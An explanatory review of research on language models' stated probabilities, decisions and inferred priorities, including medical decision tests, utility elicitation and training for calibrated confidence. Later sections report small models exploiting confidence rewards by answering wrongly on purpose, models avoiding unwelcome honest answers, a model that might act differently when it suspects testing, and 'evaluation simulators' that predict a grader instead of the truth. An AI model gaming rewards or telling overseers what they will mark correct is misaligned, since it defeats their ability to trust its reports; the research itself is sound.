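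An agent that maximises its expected points should switch to "yes" at a probability of 20% in all three. The strongest models came close. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often needed to be more confident before saying "yes" to a bet. Risk aversion could explain that higher threshold, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but don't always translate them into probabilities in the same way.

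An observer who took the instructions at face value would misread such a model, because each wording would suggest a different cost ratio.

How researchers ask for a probability can also affect the answer. Yamin and colleagues told models that their reports would be scored with the quadratic rule. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's reports about as much as repeating the same question would have, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's considerably more.

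### Different runs of one model

The same model can reach different conclusions in different conversations, which complicates talk of what "the model" believes. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

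In one run, a model might notice that a Werewolf player changed their story and become suspicious, while in another it overlooks the change. Smolin and Wilder found that answers from one run could help predict decisions in another, but answers from the same run as the decision generally predicted it better.

It is hard to learn the credence behind a model's particular decision, because asking in a fresh conversation may elicit a credence from a different run, while asking in the same conversation may change the decision. Pal and colleagues found that smaller models responded to challenges more consistently when they had to state their confidence along with their answers.

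Unlike a person, though, a model can continue the same conversation in two separate copies. An observer can let it reason, copy the conversation, and then ask for a probability in one copy and a decision in the other. Smolin and Wilder's experiment used this method.

### Wrong probabilities and unused ones

A bad decision can come from a wrong probability or from failing to act on a right one. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) separated these causes by giving models problems with known answers. Each problem included a table of past cases, and each case had an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features. The model then estimated the probability of the outcome in a new case and, in a separate conversation, made a decision with stated costs.

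Suppose the true probability is 0.3, and the loss is 8 for a missed case and 2 for a false alarm. Answering "yes" has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and answering "no" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the model should answer "yes". If it answers "no", its expected loss is higher by 1. That extra loss comes from the wrong report if the model reported 0.1, and from not acting on the report if it reported 0.3.

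The next table shows both kinds of loss for problems with three features, as a share of the largest possible loss.

| Model | Loss from wrong reports | Loss from not acting on reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high reasoning | 0.005 | 0.000 |
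| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal reasoning | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.017 | 0.131 |

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini acted on their reports almost perfectly. Their remaining losses may not be mistakes, because the true probability depended only on how many features were present and the prompt didn't say so. These losses almost disappeared when Sun and colleagues instead took the right answer to be the frequency among past cases with exactly the same features.

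Sun and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the models' decisions. They posed the same decision at nine cost ratios, which set the cutoff for a "yes" at probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If a model answers "yes" at every cutoff up to 30% and "no" from 40% upwards, its decisions imply a belief between 30% and 40%. No single belief is consistent with answering "yes" at 20%, "no" at 30% and "yes" again at 40%.

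GPT-5.5 with reasoning always had a single switch point. Without reasoning, it had one in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. For Qwen 3.6, the range was 45% to 71%. Llama 4 Scout with reasoning always had one when there were no features, but only 56% of the time when there were five.

When a model's decisions had a single switch point, the beliefs they revealed were close to the reported ones for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning, and less close for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3.6. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it excludes every case in which their decisions revealed no single belief.

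Part of the problem without reasoning is arithmetic. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision, it reliably chose the best action with reasoning turned on, but only 87% to 90% of the time without it.

Reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the difference between these results and the inconsistent bets. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong reasoning model, was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The tasks also differed. Sun and colleagues gave models all the evidence they needed, whereas the betting models had to forecast real-world events.

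Training can also improve a model's reported probabilities much more than its decisions, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to report more accurate probabilities of hail. Its loss from wrong reports fell by 0.125, but the total loss from decisions it made in separate conversations fell by only 0.024. When they trained it on decisions alone, the total loss from its decisions fell by 0.184, but the loss from wrong reports fell by only 0.020. If the reports and decisions had come from a single belief, improving one should have improved the other much more.

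*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about their chances of success. An overconfident model could act exactly as its estimates imply and still take on too many tasks where failure has serious consequences.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

A model's reports can also contradict one another. The probabilities that a patient is ill and that she isn't should add up to 1, and rewording a claim shouldn't change its probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models often broke such rules when they gave the probabilities in separate conversations. Stronger models mostly followed them within a single conversation, where they could refer to their earlier answers.

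A model's probability for a whole group should also equal the average of its probabilities for the parts, weighted by their size. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of patients smoke, and that the risk of a disease is 40% for smokers and 10% for everyone else. Its estimate for a patient whose smoking habits are unknown should then be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. If it gives 30% when asked for that risk directly, its estimates are inconsistent.

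Yamin and colleagues ran this kind of check in their four medical tasks. The models were usually much less consistent than a standard statistical method trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* also found widespread inconsistency. Combining a model's estimates for the parts of a population gave more accurate results than asking it about the whole population directly, so the 19% may be the better number.

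Models also have trouble revising probabilities when they receive new evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) reported inconsistencies in models' probabilistic beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models without reasoning failed to update accurately, even in a simple problem with an exact answer. Probabilities can also change without new evidence. When models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in *From Drift to Coherence*, the probabilities of their answers drifted at first. Model size seems to help with some of these problems. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

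People's probabilities don't always add up either, and Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent can sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs and still act on them. But an observer then has to decide which number to use. If a model gives a 30% chance that a patient is ill, but in another conversation gives a 60% chance that she isn't, its credence that she is ill could be 30% or 40%. As with Ines's reports about drought, the choice can noticeably change the priorities the observer infers.

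## Can a language model's priorities be recovered from its probabilities and decisions?

A hospital may ask a language model whether a patient is ill without saying how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. The model's decisions still imply a relative weight for the two errors, which the hospital would probably like to know. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer this weight from models' reported probabilities and decisions. They used the same models and four medical tasks as the group's earlier study of whether models' decisions fit their reported probabilities.

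### Fitting costs to decisions

The procedure has three steps:

1. Describe a patient and ask the model for the probability of illness.
2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask whether the model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If it answers that it can't, count that as deferring.
3. After many patients, have a computer search for the costs that make the model's decisions most probable, given the probabilities it reported.

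The doctor's treatment threshold used two costs, c_FP for a false alarm and c_FN for a missed illness. This setup adds a third, c_D, for deferring. As before, answering "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and answering "not ill" has an expected cost of p × c_FN, but p is now the model's reported probability. Deferring costs c_D regardless of p.

A perfectly consistent model would always choose the cheapest option. Since real models don't, Yamin and colleagues used a logit model, a standard tool in economics that makes cheaper options more likely without making them certain:

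P(option) = exp(−expected cost of that option) / Σ exp(−expected cost of each option)

Suppose the best-fitting losses are 5 for a false alarm, 20 for a missed illness and 2 for deferring. At p = 0.3, the expected losses are 3.5 for answering "ill", 6 for answering "not ill" and 2 for deferring. The formula predicts that the model will defer about 81% of the time, answer "ill" 18% of the time and answer "not ill" 1% of the time.

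Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because a model with costs twice as large and decisions twice as noisy would behave identically. Here c_FN/c_FP is 4, so the model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, like the doctor who started treatment at 0.2. The ratio c_D/c_FP is 0.4, so deferring is preferable to answering "ill" when the risk of a false alarm is above 40%. Apart from the noise, the model answers "ill" above p = 0.6 and "not ill" below p = 0.1, and defers in between. If c_D/c_FP were 0.8, it would have no reason to defer and would switch from "not ill" to "ill" at p = 0.2.

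### Models' own accounts of their costs

It would be simpler to ask a model for its costs directly. Yamin and colleagues asked each model to put numbers on the three costs, both for the task in general and for particular patients. They then counted how often the model's decision had the lowest expected cost under each set of numbers, given the probability it had reported.

| Model | Decisions matching its own general costs | Decisions matching its own costs for the patient | Decisions matching the fitted costs |
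|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The models' own numbers generally exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied.

The fitted costs had an advantage in this comparison, since the computer chose them to suit these very decisions. Even so, they didn't always win. For Llama 4 Scout, the model's own costs for each patient matched more decisions than the fitted costs on three of the four tasks, including 68% against 50% for heart disease. Only its diabetes results put the fitted costs slightly ahead overall. (This can happen because the computer looks for the costs that make the whole set of decisions most probable, which isn't the same as getting the most exact matches.)

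The models were asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting medical decisions, so their answers may describe good practice rather than inaccurately describe their own. A doctor might sincerely say that a missed illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm, yet treat patients as if it counted four times as much. Whichever the models' answers describe, the hospital couldn't use them to predict what the model would do.

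Fitted costs can also match a model's decisions closely while revealing little about its priorities. Some models deferred almost every time on some tasks, which put their fitted cost of deferring close to zero. On diabetes, the fitted costs matched 99% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its own costs matched none. A model that nearly always defers would produce figures like these. Its decisions would imply a low cost of deferring, but would reveal almost nothing about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

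### Telling a model which costs to use

A hospital might not care what a model's priorities are as long as it can replace them. Yamin and colleagues put a set of costs in the prompt, asked the model for decisions again and fitted new costs to those decisions.

Suppose a model's fitted ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms is 2, and the prompt asks for a ratio of 8. If the new fitted ratio is 4, the model has gone halfway, because it has made one of the two doublings required. A ratio of 16 would overshoot, and a ratio of 1 would move in the wrong direction. Among the models tested, GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to undershoot, Llama 4 Scout to overshoot, and DeepSeek R1 to move the wrong way. GPT-5 also moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

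Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.5's results in Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest, although those experiments didn't offer the option of deferring.

### Telling a model the probability

If a model's decisions came from a belief and a separate set of costs, it should be possible to correct the belief without changing the costs. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding an estimated probability of illness to the decision prompt. One version used the true probability, and another used the probability the same model had reported in a different conversation.

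Both versions made the models much more consistent. The fitted costs matched 85% to 100% of decisions, up from 61% to 82%. But the fitted costs also changed. The models deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost.

This is especially odd when the prompt supplied the model's own number, which contained no new information about the patient. Perhaps the model hadn't been using that number before. Or perhaps it treated the number as someone else's careful estimate, since the prompt presented it only as a probability that "has been estimated". A model that trusted the estimate would assign less value to further tests. The fitting procedure does not represent beliefs about the value of more evidence, so it would record this change as a higher penalty for deferring.

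Some of the drop in deferring may also come from the sample answer that each prompt included to show the format, rather than from the probabilities. The sample read "Can decide: No" in the plain prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts with a probability. If models tend to copy the sample, they would defer less often in the prompts with a probability.

### Predicted gains and actual gains

Yamin and colleagues tested whether dividing a model's decisions into beliefs and costs helps predict how much an intervention will improve them. They chose benchmark costs and added up the cost of the model's errors and deferrals, given which patients were actually ill. If an intervention reduced that total from 100 to 80, the gain was 20%. They then predicted each gain by simulating an agent that always picks the option with the lowest expected cost, and changing its probabilities, its costs or both.

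| Intervention on the model | Change made in the simulation | Correlation between predicted and actual gains |
|---|---|---|
| State the benchmark costs in the prompt | Use the benchmark costs | 0.56 |
| State the benchmark costs in the prompt | Use the costs fitted after the intervention | 0.91 |
| Supply the true probability | Use the true probabilities | −0.26 |
| Supply the true probability | Use the true probabilities and the costs fitted after the intervention | 0.75 |

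Forecasts of an instruction's benefit that assume the model will follow it exactly are moderately good (0.56). A change in costs alone, with the reported probabilities held fixed, mostly accounts for what the instruction did (0.91). This suggests that the forecasts fell short because the models adopted the stated costs imperfectly.

If supplying the true probability changed only a model's beliefs, predicted and actual gains should have a strong positive correlation. The correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones. Assuming that beliefs and costs both change gives a better account (0.75).

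The simulation uses costs fitted to the same decisions whose results it then predicts, so the two high correlations are less impressive than they look. A hospital could use the fitted costs to diagnose how a prompt changed a model, but not to predict a prompt's effect before trying it.

### How reliable are the fitted costs?

Fitted costs depend on the reported probabilities, so Yamin and colleagues checked how much errors in those probabilities would affect the results. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median ratios by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient instead of using one changed the median ratios by less than 2%.

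They also tried asking for the probability in a prompt that stated the costs. This changed the fitted ratios little for most models. The ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms typically shifted by 0.1 to 0.2, but by about 0.6 for Llama 4 Scout. The main results use the plain prompt, partly because the probabilities reported under it captured more of the information in the decisions for three of the four models.

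The checks are reassuring about random errors, but they could miss a consistent bias. If a model always reported a higher probability than the one it acted on, the fitted ratio would be too low, and averaging a hundred reports wouldn't correct it.

The procedure also assumes that every missed illness is equally bad, and that deferring is equally bad whether or not the patient is ill. But a delay is much worse for a child with a dangerous infection than for a healthy one. If a model's decisions reflect this difference, a single penalty for deferring will fit them poorly, and the model will look less consistent than it is.

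The evidence comes from three models, one of them tested at two settings. The models read short lists of findings written as sentences, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The fitted ratios describe how those models handled those prompts, and a hospital would have to repeat the exercise with its own model and cases.

### Asking models to choose between outcomes

An older and more ambitious approach is to recover a model's priorities across many subjects at once. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer.

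The answers varied between repetitions, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit the answers.

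Larger models gave answers that fitted this scheme better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. No fixed ranking allows a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed one. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democrats winning, weighted by the model's estimates of their chances.

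The best-known results are exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, for the utility of N lives in each country. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, though its answer to a direct question might be that it doesn't prefer one country's people.

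Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences, since nothing happens to anyone after the model picks an option. They presented the options to GPT-4o as observations and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, not whom it would save. This wording invites the model to treat each option as news, as in Richard Jeffrey's theory, and to consider what else would be true. An exchange rate between lives could therefore combine how much the model values the lives with what it infers from hearing about them. An observer can't separate the two without eliciting those inferences.

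Mazeika and colleagues found some links between the fitted utilities and other behaviour. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These questions were also hypothetical. The medical study is narrower but has an advantage for anyone deploying a model, because it fits costs to the kind of decision the model will make. A hospital can't predict how a model will treat a doubtful case of heart disease from its preferences about outcomes such as a fall in global poverty.

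### Later tests of coherence

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 models repeatedly choose between two tasks and then carry out the one it chose. The tasks included answering questions from Quora and starting on professional assignments in fields such as real estate and finance.

The models had clear preferences by this measure. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, declining about 86% of the time when they would otherwise have declined half the time. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative.

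Wang and colleagues report that more capable models were again more coherent, but part of this result depends on models that strongly favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what it is. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 across all 20 models and −0.60 without the models that had the strongest position biases. On the professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

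Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because, they argue, choices are incoherent whatever causes the cycles. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but less helpful for finding out what a model prefers, because a weak model that always picks the first option may have no preference about the tasks. A more capable model might look more coherent only because it no longer always picks the first option. Mazeika and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would have seemed indifferent. Some of the increase in decisiveness they found in larger models could therefore also come from those models no longer doing this.

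A model's choices reveal stable preferences only if they don't depend on how the options are labelled. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats this as a condition to test, along with others such as consistent rankings, because nothing in a language model's design guarantees them.

Even coherent choices wouldn't identify a single set of priorities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains a theorem about people choosing bundles of goods at different prices. A person's choices fit some utility function if and only if the choices pass a certain consistency test, but many utility functions may fit the same choices. Observing more choices narrows the set of possible functions, and so do assumptions about the function's form, such as the three costs in the medical study.

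A person who strongly prefers one outcome to another will usually work harder to get it. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' work by using the models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them. Making a model perform the task it chooses is a better test than asking a hypothetical question, but the model has a real stake in the choice only if it cares which task it does.

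### If the costs fit, does the model want anything?

Suppose we could predict nearly all of a model's medical decisions by assuming that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Some philosophers would say that the model then really does want to avoid missed illnesses, and wants this four times as much as it wants to avoid false alarms. On their view, called interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its actions. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to ChatGPT in 2025. For an interpretationist, wanting something is just acting in a way that fits the right pattern, so the four-to-one ratio describes what the model wants rather than giving a clue to a hidden want.

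*AI Wellbeing* (2025) supports separating this question from the question of consciousness. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether their brains could produce conscious experience. The paper concludes that any viable form of interpretationism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires too.

*AI Wellbeing* describes how Daniel Dennett and other interpretationists answer the objection that their theory attributes beliefs and desires too generously. They require such talk to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. We could predict a thermometer's readings very well by saying that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to display the truth, but this doesn't explain the thermometer better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

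This reply would also rule out some of the medical results. If a model defers on nearly every diabetes case, the rule "always defer" predicts its decisions as well as any estimate of the cost it assigns to each kind of error. The case for real priorities is stronger when the fitted costs predict something a simpler rule would not, such as how the model's decisions will change when the probability of illness rises.

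The case for attributing priorities to a model would be stronger if the same priorities explained its decisions across different prompts. Desires that change whenever the question is reworded don't explain much, so an interpretationist gains little by saying that a model's desires changed when it defers less after reading its own probability. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet several philosophical conditions for having internal representations of the world. They are more tentative about whether models' outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as attempts to reach goals.

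Yamin and colleagues avoid the issue by claiming only to describe observable behaviour, and Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. Such a description may be enough for a hospital to predict a model's routine decisions. But a model could weigh errors sensibly whenever it suspected it was being tested and quite differently at other times. Interpretationists can answer that the model's desires depend on everything it would do, including when nobody is checking. The hospital, however, has to use the decisions it has seen to estimate how the model weighs errors.

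## Can training make an AI system report its confidence honestly?

A hospital that infers a model's priorities from its reported probabilities needs those reports to be honest. Developers can try to encourage honesty through reinforcement learning, much as the editor did by paying Omar. The model produces many answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward includes a proper scoring rule, training should favour honest probabilities.

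Most reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers has rewarded models only for being right, which encourages them to guess.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues compare such models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 5% sure expects 0.05 points from guessing and 0 from leaving a blank, so guessing is always worthwhile.

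Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model says "I don't know" to the 40 questions it can't answer and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and, on average, scores 64 and gives 36 false answers. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will therefore usually pick the one that makes up answers when it doesn't know.

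When Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, they found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If it should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with credence p then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

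by answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. This is the doctor's treatment threshold again, with a false answer in place of a needless treatment. At t = 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so the cautious model still scores 60 but the guesser scores 64 − 9 × 36 = −260.

Some false answers originate before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from patterns in the rest of the text. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. But a model can later learn to decline such questions, which is why OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the claim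 that false answers are inevitable.

The problem was still common in 2026. In April, *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The website Live in the Future reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, answered a record 57% of questions correctly on the AA-Omniscience knowledge benchmark, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. The second figure measures how readily the model guesses, not its calibration, because a model could guess while saying it was only 10% sure.

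### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a confidence with each answer. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the quadratic penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

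p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40.

The accuracy term is needed because, under the quadratic penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer to every question and stating 0% confidence.

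Even when the reward includes an accuracy term, its weight relative to the confidence penalty matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations are safe in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The reward must use a proper scoring rule, and a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. Damani's reward only just qualifies, because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling its quadratic penalty breaks the condition, and so does replacing it with the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit.

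The table shows a model's expected score when it gives its best answer and reports its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% always scores 0.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Damani's reward | Quadratic penalty doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

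With the doubled penalty, a model does better on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic penalty, the cutoff is about 65%. Lena had the same incentive to give a wrong answer on her test because her payments had the same proportions as the doubled penalty and her best answer had only a 40% chance of being right.

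Small models do learn to exploit these rewards. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They had removed some of the documents to make certain questions harder.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on medium questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
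| Damani's reward | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Quadratic penalty doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero, but on another the doubled penalty made hardly any difference. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will discover the trick.

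Tan and colleagues compared two kinds of reward. One penalises a slight overstatement of confidence more than an equal understatement, and the other does the reverse. A perfectly trained model would report its true chance of success under either, but models trained on the first kind were generally less overconfident.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers usually measure success in these experiments by calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 answers and 60 are right, that group's gap is 30 percentage points.

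Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, again with some documents removed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
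| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Rewarded with the scoring rule too | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Adding the scoring rule barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. It also halved the error on unfamiliar ones, where training on right answers alone had made calibration worse. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on right answers alone to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34.

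An error of 21 points is still large, though. A user who trusted such a model's "90%" might be relying on answers that were right about 70% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its confidence in them added up to more than 100%.

A model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so the 3-point error on familiar questions is less impressive than it looks. The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

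Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before this kind of training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model says. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, training can rarely reward that report, even if it would often have been a better one. Wang and colleagues proved that the training pressure on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it.

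A model with 8 billion parameters trained with Damani's reward had 39% lower accuracy on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues first taught the model to use the whole scale. They collected 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and its own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The targets still average 40%, but they also teach the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

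With this preparation, the calibration error from Damani's reward fell from 14 points to 9 on mathematics and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested four other training methods, and after preparation all five had errors of 17 to 19 points on unfamiliar tasks. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead uses the confidence a model states in both its reasoning and its answer.

All of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models may start with more accurate confidence estimates, but they may also be better at finding flaws in a reward.

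### Does calibration amount to honesty?

Suppose a model knows which 60 of its 100 answers are right but reports 60% confidence in all 100. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but none is honest, because the model knows whether each answer is right. Another model might report honestly but be badly calibrated, because it is sincerely 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time.

A scoring rule discourages the first model's behaviour, because the model would score 0.24 more per answer on average by reporting 100% and 0%. But this only brings reports closer to the model's credences about what the reward measures, which is whether an answer matches the answer key or satisfies a grader. That isn't always the same as whether the answer is true.

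Suppose a model thinks a popular belief is probably false but is 95% sure that the answer key treats it as true. If it gives the popular answer with 95% confidence, its expected reward is 0.95², or about 0.90. The answer it believes has at most a 5% chance of matching the key, so it would earn almost nothing. Training would then favour an answer the model thinks is probably false, stated with a confidence that is perfectly calibrated to the key.

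The editor pays Omar for every forecast, so he always has a reason to be honest. A trained model, however, usually gets no reward for its answers once people are using it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that developers therefore have to train the model to stay honest even when its answers earn no reward.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

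In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. They called it eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions.

Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most likely, even if it is false. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Developers might therefore hope to make a system honest by rewarding true answers.

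But a second kind of system can earn the same rewards. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as working or broken, and a model earns a reward when it agrees with the label. All the training code is simple enough for the engineer to label correctly. One model learns to say whether the code works. Another, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, learns to predict the engineer's label.

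| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, in training | Works | "Works" | "Works" | "Works" |
| Simple, in training | Broken | "Broken" | "Broken" | "Broken" |
| Subtle fault, after training | Broken | "Works" | "Broken" | "Works" |

The two models differ only when the engineer is mistaken, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

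If the engineer makes mistakes during training, the outcome depends on whether the model can predict them. Suppose the engineer mislabels 5% of the code at random. The best prediction of each label is still the truth, so an honest model gets as much reward as any other. But if the engineer always misses a certain kind of fault, a model can get more reward than an honest one by calling such code "working". Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this, every model that maximises its reward is an evaluation simulator.

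The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It has four conditions:

- The reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator is wrong in some other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between all models that earn the highest possible reward in training. This means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

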